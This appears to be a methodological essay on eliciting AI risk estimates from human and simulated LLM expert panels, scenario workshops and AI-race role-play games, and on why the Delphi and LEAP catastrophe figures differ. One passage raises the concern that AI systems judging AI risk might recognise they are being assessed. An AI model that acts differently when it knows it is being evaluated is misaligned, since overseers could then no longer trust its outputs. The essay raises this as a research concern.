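In the larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of criminal groups, the attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. That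 model contained ten quantities, including the chance of success at several stages of the attack. The experts estimated each quantity at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 estimates.

Each estimate consisted of the four numbers used in the IDEA protocol, so the 50 estimates in a round required 200 numbers, with written reasons. There were two rounds. At six minutes per estimate, a round would take five hours, not counting the reading. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues put the commitment at up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part (21%), whereas 55% of those invited to the pilot had accepted. The heavier workload is an obvious explanation for the lower rate, but the two invitations also went to different people.

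The organisers changed the preparation to correct several weaknesses of the pilot. They now defined "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. They gave experts baseline figures, incident reports and similar past cases, as well as forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises. Experts made all their first estimates in their own time, which spread out the work and kept those estimates independent of the discussion. Superforecasters then led an online meeting and questioned the experts' reasons. Everyone then revised their answers alone. To save effort, the organisers skipped any probability whose baseline was already at least 85%, because AI could add little to it.

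At the meeting, experts gave reasons that their numerical estimates alone would not have shown. On the number of criminal groups, some argued that technical skill is not the main obstacle for newcomers, who also need money and a reputation that makes their threats believable. Others expected AI to let newcomers work without established partners. On whether victims would pay, many found it hard to infer an AI's skill at negotiation from its success at hacking puzzles.

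To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's stated ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this process many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers, because combining one expert's estimate of the number of groups with another's estimate of the chance of success could produce a scenario that neither believes in.

### Where tiredness and misreading can enter

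*Scalable Delphi*, which reanalysed the experts' answers, reports that they left 13% of the spaces for written reasons blank. The reasons they gave averaged 234 characters, or about 40 words. The experts may have left blanks because they were tired, or because they had nothing to add to their previous answer. Nobody has reported whether blanks became more common towards the end, which would help distinguish these explanations. An organiser can check this, and can also vary the order of the quantities between experts so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones.

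Murray and colleagues noticed two other odd answers. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and the expert may have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels of AI ability. Either answer could be a mistake or a considered opinion. An expert might believe, for example, that AI makes no difference to a particular quantity. The expert's written reason is the best way to tell, so an answer without one is hard to interpret.

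The structure of the risk model can itself cause errors, because each stage's probability assumes that the attackers have already completed the previous stage. Suppose there are three stages, each with an 80% chance of success once the attackers reach it. The chance of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. An expert who misses the condition might instead give the chance of completing every stage up to that point, which is 80%, then 64%, then 51%. Multiplying those answers gives 26%, so the misreading roughly halves the estimated risk, even though each answer looks plausible by itself.

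A mistake in the supplied baseline would affect everyone. Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers would accept the baseline figures without question. They sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three and written reasons to support the false figures. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who notices only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight.

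### The shortage of people who know both fields

Organisers in other fields may find recruitment even harder. Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to have expertise in both AI and biology than in both AI and cybersecurity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants thought that meaningful estimates require people with deep knowledge of both AI and the risk in question, and that such people are very scarce. Four of the paper's eleven authors work at SaferAI, so this is partly an insider's view, but the nine acceptances from 43 invitations support it.

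The workshop's participants suggested generalist forecasters as a partial substitute for specialists. They noted that some superforecasters match specialists on certain questions, but doubted that they would do so on new and highly technical ones. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether superforecasters can judge how much an AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

Superforecasters' poor record on AI progress matters less for SaferAI's questions, because the organiser tells everyone how capable the AI is. Participants still have to estimate how criminals, companies and defences respond. This takes specialist knowledge for the technical stages of an attack, but past rates may matter more for the number of criminal groups or the size of ransoms, so forecasters or insurance analysts could do well on those questions.

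The shortage is another reason to split a question by expertise, but in the December study the same nine cybersecurity experts estimated all ten quantities, including how often victims pay. Murray and colleagues kept the group together because working on one quantity helps people estimate the next. An organiser could keep that benefit by letting everyone read the whole risk model but counting each person's estimates only for the quantities they know about.

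### Simulated experts beside human ones

The other eight risk models used simulated experts. Murray and colleagues described five invented specialists with different backgrounds and habits of thought, and had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as each one. Claude first analysed what solving the puzzle would require, then gave an estimate and its reasons. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

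The researchers also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware questions. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% apart. For open-ended quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow when the risk model multiplies the estimates together. If a simulated panel agrees with humans on the chance of success but gives half their estimates for the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack, its estimate of total risk is one eighth of theirs. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

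Some simulated answers were impossible. The AI sometimes estimated that a model that could solve a harder puzzle would help criminals less than one that could solve only an easier puzzle, even though the instructions said the first model could solve both. The total risk implied by the human answers rose steadily with the imagined AI's capability, perhaps because the experts saw all five capability levels side by side. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Unlike the humans, they did not become less certain as that capability increased.

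Overly narrow ranges can even make AI appear to reduce risk. For open-ended quantities, the method calculates an average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the baseline has a range of 1 to 15 and a most likely value of 2, the average is 4. Suppose a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 3 but gives a range of only 2 to 5. The average falls to about 3.2, even though the expert thinks AI makes things worse. Murray and colleagues believe this effect helps explain why estimated risk was lower with the AI of 2025 than with no AI in two of the nine models.

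*Scalable Delphi* describes a rerun of the same ransomware questions with two other AI models, using similar personas and two rounds of estimates. The table shows the median final answers for the most capable AI that the experts considered. The last row is the product of the two rows above it, divided by the baseline.

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
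| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts compared with baseline | 1 | 6 | 4.2 | 79 |

After receiving the same information, one simulated panel expected about four times as many attacks and another expected 79 times as many. Both mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement, and differed only in how much they thought those obstacles would hold criminals back, so their written reasons don't explain the gap.

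In a rerun of the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 percentage points of group A's on average, and Opus 4.1's were about 13 points away. The two human groups were nearly 17 points apart. In SaferAI's own earlier tests, simulated experts had instead resembled the more cautious humans. When human groups disagree this much, a simulated panel can match one of them closely without being right.

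### Tests with known answers

*Scalable Delphi* therefore also used questions with known answers. A simulated panel estimated one AI system's hidden score on a cybersecurity benchmark after seeing the other systems' scores and descriptions. Across three benchmarks, panels of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for a simple average of the other scores. The models probably didn't rely much on memory, because they missed by 13 to 19 points when asked for the Cybench scores without any context.

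These results show that simulated experts can make good use of relevant evidence. They give less reason to trust the ransomware estimates, because a system's score is fairly easy to guess from the scores of similar systems, but there is no comparable set of cases for predicting how criminals will react to a new technology. The panels were also sometimes overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

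### How persona and context changed the answers

In a simulated panel, personas replace recruitment and the supplied text replaces background reading. The choice of persona made little difference. In the first round of the ransomware rerun, two personas on the same AI model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists saw a summary of one another's views, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Replacing the five specialists in the pilot rerun with five identical superforecasters moved the average by only 2 or 3 points. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five, and an organiser who wants a second opinion should use a different model.

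Context mattered far more. In the benchmark test, when the researchers removed the names and descriptions of the AI systems and benchmarks, the panels could barely tell strong systems from weak ones. The researchers also repeated a well-known expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Adding later measurements lowered GPT-5.1's median forecasts by 11% to 28%, even for the year 2300. This shows that a simulated panel responds to new evidence, but nobody can yet say whether its forecasts moved by the right amount.

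The wording of one question had the largest effect. The ransomware worksheet gave 30% as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as their average payment. Experts then had to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, as the organisers intended. In both simulated panels, four of the five members multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. Their reading was reasonable, but the risk model already included the chance of payment separately, so using their answer would have counted that chance twice and reduced the average loss to about $50,000. Once the researchers reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

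Discussion made this misunderstanding worse in one panel. The only Opus 4.1 panellist who had started from the intended figure cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that it was unusually high. Its GPT-5.1 counterpart kept its estimate and correctly guessed that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. People who read a question correctly can also give way to a majority who misread it, so a facilitator should ask anyone with an outlying estimate how they understood the question before anyone revises.

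This suggests that organisers could use simulated panels to test their questions, even if the panels' estimates are inaccurate. Running all 50 ransomware questions through GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11. An organiser could do this before sending anything to human experts, and rewrite any questions that the simulated panellists interpret in different ways.

Using simulated estimates in the final result is harder to justify. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate. But Jackson and colleagues point out that asking AI systems to judge the dangers of AI is circular, especially if future systems recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even where the simulated one forecasts just as well.

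### Choices that nobody tested

In the two human workshops, the organisers did not experimentally vary the invitation, the choice of experts, the background material, the baseline, the order of the puzzles, the training or the use of superforecasters to lead the discussion. Comparing the workshops doesn't separate the effects of these choices, because nearly all of them changed at once. The reruns with simulated experts did vary the evidence, the wording and the personas, but people may react differently, for example because a tired expert may skip a long briefing that an AI model reads in full.

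The December format would suit such an experiment because each expert makes many estimates. The organiser could show every expert the baselines for a random half of the ten quantities and reveal the other baselines after the first round. Nine experts would then make about 225 first-round estimates with a baseline and 225 without one. These would not count as 450 independent results, because one person's answers are related. But comparing each expert's estimates with and without a baseline would give a small panel a better chance of detecting an effect than splitting it into groups of four and five.

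## Preparing workshops that write or play out scenarios

Some AI workshops aim to produce scenarios rather than a number. Participants write several stories about how the next decade could go, or play the parts of governments and companies and record their decisions. Organisers of these workshops face the same choices about participants, invitations and reading. They also usually write the opening of the story, which gives them more influence over the result.

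### What makes a set of scenarios good

A Delphi forecast is supposed to describe a likely outcome, but OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* points out that any one scenario may have a low probability. A scenario therefore can't be scored by how close it came to the truth, but a set of scenarios can be judged on coverage, internal consistency, surprise and usefulness.

Coverage is how much of the plausible range a set of scenarios includes, "from the expected to the wildcard" in the words of *The Current state of scenario development* (2007). A scenario is internally consistent if each step follows from the ones before. For example, a story in which a country loses its supply of AI chips but keeps training larger models has to explain how. Surprise matters because change often comes in sudden jumps. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, warns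 that some surprises go far beyond what people could previously conceive. An organiser can roughly measure surprise by asking participants beforehand what they expect the workshop to raise, then counting the ideas it raises that nobody listed. A scenario is useful if someone would make a different decision after working through it.

In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Wright and Goodwin describe a common way to write scenarios. Participants list what is certain and uncertain about the future and group the items that affect one another. They pick the two groups with the greatest impact and uncertainty, and give each two possible outcomes. Combining the outcomes produces four stories that an organisation can use to test its plans. For AI, the two uncertainties might be how fast the technology improves and whether the leading states cooperate.

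The method covers fewer possible futures than it appears to. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each have 32 combinations, and participants write stories for only four. If they had picked a different pair of uncertainties, they might have written very different stories. Wright and Goodwin add that the method leaves out events with no visible cause in the present, and that participants tend to write about whatever is in the news. Scenario planners often invite outsiders with contrary opinions to counter this, but Wright and Goodwin note that nobody has evaluated how well this works.

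### How a story changes people's estimates

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely, though it may make it more convincing. If a scenario has five steps, each with a 60% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario has about an 8% chance. A sixth such step reduces that to under 5%. People who judge the longer scenario more likely commit the conjunction fallacy, because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. Wright and Goodwin cite research, including a 2001 review by Gregory and Duran, showing that people who imagine a sequence of events overestimate its probability, especially when each event seems to cause the next.

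A scenario's ending can be likely even if the scenario itself is unlikely. If six mutually exclusive routes lead to the same disaster and each has a 5% chance, the disaster has a 30% chance. Rejecting one detailed scenario as far-fetched therefore doesn't show that its ending is unlikely.

Imagining an outcome can be enough to change how likely people think it is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but predictions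 of the team's results did not show the effect. Asking students to also explain the imagined outcome made no difference.

The two groups imagined opposite outcomes, so the experiments show that their expectations diverged, but not which group's expectations changed, or whether both did. Imagining an event may also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, attribute the difference to how easily people can picture the event. An AI disaster story that is easy to picture could therefore raise a panel's estimates, and one that is hard to picture could lower them, even if neither contains any evidence.

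### Whether several stories cure the problem

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether reading several contrasting scenarios reminds people how uncertain the future is. In the experiments reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios. But Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that psychology students became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago after reading one or more scenarios. Schoemaker's experiments, unlike Kuhn and Sniezek's, had no control group, so the business students might have widened their ranges simply because they answered twice.

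A far-fetched scenario added to cover more possibilities could lead participants to narrow their ranges. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* notes that people asked to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes did this because they did not believe their own reasons.

The best evidence from working experts comes from three workshops on American transport, reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). Invited experts judged whether a planning agency should make various investments over the next 30 years. They answered before seeing any scenario, and again after each had read and discussed one randomly assigned scenario. In the afternoon, everyone heard about all the scenarios and answered a third time.

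At the second workshop, held at a port, experts changed 71% of their judgements after a single scenario. The table shows how those changes depended on whether the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario.

| Investment in the expert's scenario | Changed judgements | Became more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% |
| Neither useful nor wasteful | 156 | 48% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 31% |

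The experts were supposed to judge the investments for the real future, but their answers moved towards what would suit the scenario they had just read. Reading the scenario may not explain the whole shift, because the experts had also discussed it together and their own votes determined which investments counted as useful. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements.

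Seeing all the scenarios barely changed the experts' average confidence, which was 81.1% at the start and 81.4% at the end. It did seem to make their recommendations more flexible. At the third workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way to invest fell from 65% to 50%. However, there was no control group, and the questionnaire showed which options were flexible, so some experts may have guessed what the organisers hoped to see. On this evidence, an organiser can expect several scenarios to make people's plans more flexible, but can't rely on them to correct overconfidence.

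### Forty-three games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at effective altruism conferences. The rest were for existing groups, such as university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, usually with 8 to 12 players. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth. At least 39 games included people working, or training to work, in AI development or governance.

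The designers set much of the game in advance. Two teams play governments, normally those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years, during which a team takes up to two policy actions, some of them in secret, and decides how to use its research capacity. Research follows a set path that ends in AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. The facilitator decides the result of each action, and a dice roll usually helps determine whether the final AI is safe.

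Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the storylines that kept recurring, along with the rules most relevant to them. The table gives five.

| Recurring storyline | Related rule |
|---|---|
| Companies advance faster than governments can respond | The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| US elections disrupt international agreements | The United States holds an election every two turns, partly decided by dice |
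| Parties to a treaty break it | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply |
| Teams compete for researchers, data and computing power | These determine how fast a team's research advances |
| The side that is losing attacks near the end | Teams have victory conditions and scores for military and cyber power |

The facilitators came away more worried about a war over AI. They also concluded that good outcomes almost always require rivals to coordinate.

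### Following one technology through three roles

*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent workshop that looked at a single use of AI in more detail. "Violet teaming" means looking both for ways to attack a technology and for ways to make it safe and workable in society. The organisers brought together specialists in disease monitoring, AI and biology, government programmes, and security. They put participants in groups of four or five and tried to include all four kinds of expertise in each.

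In the first session, the groups advised the US Department of Defense on which AI tools would most improve detection of unknown germs. In the second, they played well-resourced attackers deciding whether to acquire the tools they had just proposed. In the third, they played officials who had to put the tools into use while dealing with the dangers. The organisers explained the whole sequence at the start. They thought people discussed misuse more openly because they knew they would get a chance to fix the problems.

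When playing attackers, the groups concluded that designing a biological weapon with the tools would be slower and more complicated than using simpler methods. They were more worried that someone could feed the system false data and hide a real attack among many false alarms. One group suggested that officials telephone the laboratory before acting on an alarming result.

The attackers were asked to describe how the tools would help them. Their conclusion went against that task, which makes it more credible than one the task encouraged. However, it applies only to the tools in the exercise, which participants had proposed for their benefits. The third session is weaker evidence on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because the officials were asked to find a way forward and would have failed at that task if they had rejected the technology.

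The organisers had also left some details of the second session open. Groups spent time arguing about what to focus on, but these discussions produced the most valuable new ideas. An organiser who wants unexpected ideas can leave such gaps, but one who wants to compare groups should give them all the same details. Batalis and colleagues would also give participants more background next time, because conversations sometimes wandered when people lacked shared basic knowledge.

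### From "most games" to "likely"

If something happens in most games, it is tempting to conclude that it will probably happen in reality. But a game can only show how often it happens under the game's own assumptions. If S is the storyline and A stands for those assumptions, its probability in the real world is

**P(S) = P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | not A) × (1 − P(A))**

Suppose a storyline occurs in 34 of 43 games, or 79%. If there is a 20% chance that the real world resembles the game in the ways that matter, and the storyline has a 10% chance of happening if it doesn't, the storyline's overall probability is 0.79 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 24%. Running another hundred games would make the 79% figure more precise, but wouldn't help to estimate the 20% or the 10%.

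Even the 79% figure depends on who plays and who runs the game. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design it, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote about the patterns they saw. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so their account of the others relies more on memory. Because the games share these influences, they provide much less evidence than 43 independent games would.

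A storyline that follows from a rule may be realistic, but it is less informative than one where players could easily have done something else. The designers already knew that the United States holds a presidential election every four years, so an election that disrupts the game is not new evidence that elections matter. By contrast, in almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety.

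That is the most striking result, but it is hard to apply to real companies. The victory conditions rewarded teams for getting there first, the game was about to end, and nobody would die if the dice went badly. In some games, players had agreed to pause development earlier. The result is fair evidence that concern about safety may not be enough to stop people once they are close to winning, but we can't use it to estimate how often a real company would go ahead.

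Conclusions about China are weaker. The facilitators saw players portray the Chinese government as consistent and careful about safety, and became more accepting of the idea that China might win the race. But most participants were young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that players who portray a country confidently do so accurately, and noticed that even Americans had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president. The games are therefore better evidence of these players' beliefs about the Chinese government than of how it would act.

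Role-play sometimes predicts real decisions. Wright and Goodwin cite a 2002 study by Green in which students who acted out six conflicts forecast their outcomes accurately. Those were individual disputes between identifiable parties, whereas a game about AI covers years of invention and politics, and its designers have to guess who the main parties will be. The game Intelligence Rising focused on large companies, but its facilitators acknowledge that smaller start-ups ended up leading much of the progress.

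An organiser can test whether a storyline depends on a rule by changing the rule. Suppose 40 groups are split at random, with 20 playing with elections and 20 without. If treaties collapse in 16 of the games with elections and 8 of those without, elections probably explain much of the difference. The game Intelligence Rising gained a new set of policy options in 2023. Games played with these options might have shown whether governments still lag behind when they have more policies to choose from, but the facilitators left those games out of their analysis.

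### The organisers' reply

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching exercise that is also useful for exploring plausible futures, not as an attempt to forecast. They deliberately set a faster pace of AI progress in the game than they expected in reality. They wanted players to consider the possibility, not to persuade anyone that it was realistic. That pace later turned out to be closer to reality than their own estimates.

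A game can teach players something useful regardless of how likely its events are. Someone who loses because a rival secretly stole their AI model has learned to ask about security. A game can also show that a plan has a flaw, and one example is enough to show that.

The defence is less convincing for how the organisers use the results. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an early description of the game, lists education and awareness among its aims, but also defines role-play as a way to "predict a possible future if certain strategies are employed". Gruetzemacher and colleagues go on to advise governments to consider strict regulation before there is firm evidence of harm, and to prepare for possible nationalisation of AI companies. These policies may be sensible, but the case for them depends partly on how likely the dangers are, which the games can't establish.

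Organisers also need to tell whether a game has taught players something or only persuaded them. The facilitators report that players' beliefs could change a great deal, and they credit the game with making radical change easier to picture. Carroll's experiments suggest that merely picturing an event can make it seem more likely. A player who leaves more worried may have understood something new, or may just have spent a day imagining a disaster. The organiser could compare these players with a group that plays a game in which AI progress stalls. If each group leaves believing that the future it played is the likely one, imagining that future changed their beliefs more than evidence did.

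### Safeguards for a scenario workshop

The 16-person workshop on mass-casualty risks could begin with four contrasting scenarios, each for a group of four.

| Group | AI progress | Leading states | Opening event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Cooperate | Two governments jointly stop the training of a model that failed a safety test |
| 2 | Fast | Compete | A government learns that a rival has copied its most advanced model |
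| 3 | Slow | Cooperate | Models barely improve for two years, and international inspectors find little to report |
| 4 | Slow | Compete | Investment collapses, and governments buy failing AI companies for military work |

Two of the four scenarios involve slow progress. Few people would write about that in a year when AI has advanced so quickly, which is a reason for the organiser to supply them. The organiser should assign people to groups at random, while making sure each group has a mix of fields and earlier views.

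Every scenario should come with a list of the organiser's assumptions and the reasons for them. For example, an organiser might write, "AI research doubles in speed every two years. We chose this pace so that the story fits into one day, and we do not consider it the most likely." The final report should repeat the assumptions beside each conclusion. "Three of the four groups saw a treaty fail" sounds like a forecast if readers aren't also told that the organiser had ruled out inspections of military sites in all four groups.

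If the workshop also needs probabilities, participants should submit them before they see any scenario, title or opening event. Organisers can ask again after each group has worked through its own scenario, and once more after everyone has heard all four, to see how much the scenarios changed the estimates. Suppose all four groups start at about 5%, then group 2 rises to 12% and group 3 falls to 3%. Because participants were assigned to scenarios at random, much of that gap probably comes from the scenarios and the discussions they started, although with four people in a group, one unusual member could also produce it.

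The organiser should publish the first estimates, with the later ones beside them. Some changes will be justified, because a scenario can reveal a route to disaster that someone had overlooked. The organiser can ask everyone who changes their estimate to name the fact or step that persuaded them. Others can check a reason such as "I hadn't realised that hospitals share a software supplier", but they can't check "it feels more real now".

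The most imaginative exercise is best left until participants have given all their estimates. Wright and Goodwin recommend starting from an extreme outcome and working backwards, and cite a 1989 experiment in which people thought of more causes for an event when they assumed it had already happened. Working backwards could uncover routes to a disaster that none of the four scenarios includes. But participants would spend an hour treating the disaster as a fact, so any probability they gave afterwards would be hard to trust.

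## Checking a finished workshop and explaining why panels disagree

Readers can judge a published estimate of AI risk only if they know how the organisers produced it. Two recent panels are useful examples to practise on because their results seem to contradict each other.

One is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute got a far lower answer from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer a survey about AI roughly once a month. In May and June 2026, LEAP's experts gave a catastrophe caused by AI a 0.3%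 chance by 2030, about one-seventieth of the Delphi study's highest figure. They gave it a 2% chance by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

### Two meanings of catastrophe

In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" was the top level of a five-level scale that covered ten kinds of harm. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, a power failure across several countries, and the global collapse of democracy. LEAP counted only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. A cyberattack that cost $200 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in LEAP.

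Losses can also reach $100 billion gradually, without any single disaster. One Delphi participant wrote that it would be a struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over the study's five years. Fraud could also reach that total. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. LEAP's median expert expects these losses to reach $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progresses slowly. With the missing years interpolated, the total for 2026 to 2030 is about $170 billion. If AI played a part in 60% of that, US fraud alone would pass the $100 billion threshold.

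LEAP's answers show how much the definition matters. In the same survey, the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031, about 50 times the same panel's estimate of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2030.

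A figure of 15% would fall within the range for the Delphi study's five most severe risks, 12.8% to 21.5%, but the panels may still disagree because they judged different kinds of events. Fifty deaths is a much lower threshold than a million, so LEAP's experts would presumably give less than 15% to an event that had to kill a million people or cost $100 billion. On the other hand, the Delphi experts could also count political harms and losses that build up slowly.

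News reports can obscure what an estimate covers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with the statement that experts see a 20% chance of AI acquiring the ability to make dangerous weapons or doing mass harm "that could kill millions". But the experts' figure also included purely financial or political catastrophes.

Readers also cannot add the 18 risks together, because the categories overlap, as the researchers warned in a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026). One AI-designed epidemic, for example, could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competition between developers and failure of governance. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10% if all 18 figures described the same disaster.

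### Who answered and what they were asked

The panels also differed in almost every other way. The LEAP details come from the Forecasting Research Institute and from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers LEAP's first three surveys.

| | Delphi study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about policy | No new AI-specific safeguards | None |
| Who was eligible | People with two years in a relevant role or three contributions to research on AI risk and governance | Prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers |
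| Recruitment | Emails, nominations by participants, an open form and professional networks | Invitations to listed candidates, and nominations by participants |
| Question format | Divide 100 points among five levels of harm | Give a probability for each date |
| Rounds | Three, with other people's answers shown in between | One survey |
| Drop-out | 214 of 272 finished | Completions fell 23% after the first survey and 4% after the second |
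| Average reported | Mean | Median |

The policy assumption explains a difference of about a factor of two. When the Delphi experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. LEAP's experts could assume whatever policies they thought likely.

The choice of average could matter more. Suppose 80 of 100 experts answer 0.3% and the other 20 answer 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.2%, so two accurate reports of the same answers could differ sevenfold. The Delphi team has published its data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

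People give different probabilities in different formats. In the Delphi format, someone who has no idea how bad the harm will be and spreads the 100 points evenly over the five levels gives catastrophe a 20% probability. If half of the experts did this and the rest gave catastrophe 1 point, the mean would be 10.5%, just over the threshold that made the headlines. Nobody has shown that the experts answered this way, but this could be checked in the published data.

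Recruitment probably also added to the disagreement between the panels. The Delphi researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Their participants also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. LEAP recruited people for surveys about AI in general. In *Introducing LEAP*, a member of the team said that some questions about risk would appear in later surveys, so fewer people are likely to have joined because of them.

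LEAP's respondents were also a selected group. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, while staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Reweighting the responses to correct for these differences made no meaningful difference to the results. But the first three surveys were mostly about AI's capabilities and use, and the same correction might matter more for questions about catastrophe.

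Drop-out explains little. Even if all 58 people who left the Delphi study had answered zero, including them would have lowered an average of 21.5% only to about 17%.

LEAP's experts also underestimated AI progress. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 75% by 2030, a score that AI systems had passed by September 2026. Correcting this underestimate would not close the gap, because even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave only a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and 5% by 2050.

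The definition is therefore the best-supported explanation, and it may account for most of the gap. The policy assumption and the choice of average also widen it. It is impossible to say how much of the rest is due to eligibility, recruitment, question format and the three rounds, because they all changed at once. Both teams could find out by giving a random half of their experts the other team's question. The choice of panel would matter little if the Delphi experts then put the probability of a tenth of humanity dying at 0.3%, and a great deal if they put it at 5%.

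The Forecasting Research Institute separately asked four leading AI models a question similar to LEAP's, and their median answers were 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. This is weak evidence that the strict definition produces low figures for 2030 regardless of who answers, because the models may have learned from the same published forecasts as the experts.

### Records to keep from the start

An organiser can make such disputes easier to settle by recording a few things that are hard to reconstruct later, starting with a list of everyone invited, their field, their earlier view, how the organiser found them and what they replied. In the Delphi study, 826 tracked invitations produced 163 participants. The other 109 participants came by routes where nobody knows how many people saw the request. Of the 4,013 people on the lists from which LEAP recruited its four expert groups, 280 (about 7%) completed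 at least one survey.

When so few people answer, any estimate for the whole invited group depends heavily on assumptions about the rest. Suppose half of those who answer put a risk at 10% or more. If a fifth of the people invited answered, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. If 7% answered, it could be anywhere from 3.5% to 96.5%. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the argument for that depends on what the organiser knows about the people who didn't answer.

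Organisers should also keep every estimate, not only the last. Suppose a 16-person panel's median rises from 5% to 8% after the background reading. Grouping members by their earlier views, the organiser might find that the five worried members and the five doubtful ones kept their estimates, and only the six in the middle moved. The reading then most affected people without a firm opinion, and the organiser can ask them which page persuaded them. If all 16 moved towards 8% instead, the organiser should look for a number in the pack that could have anchored them.

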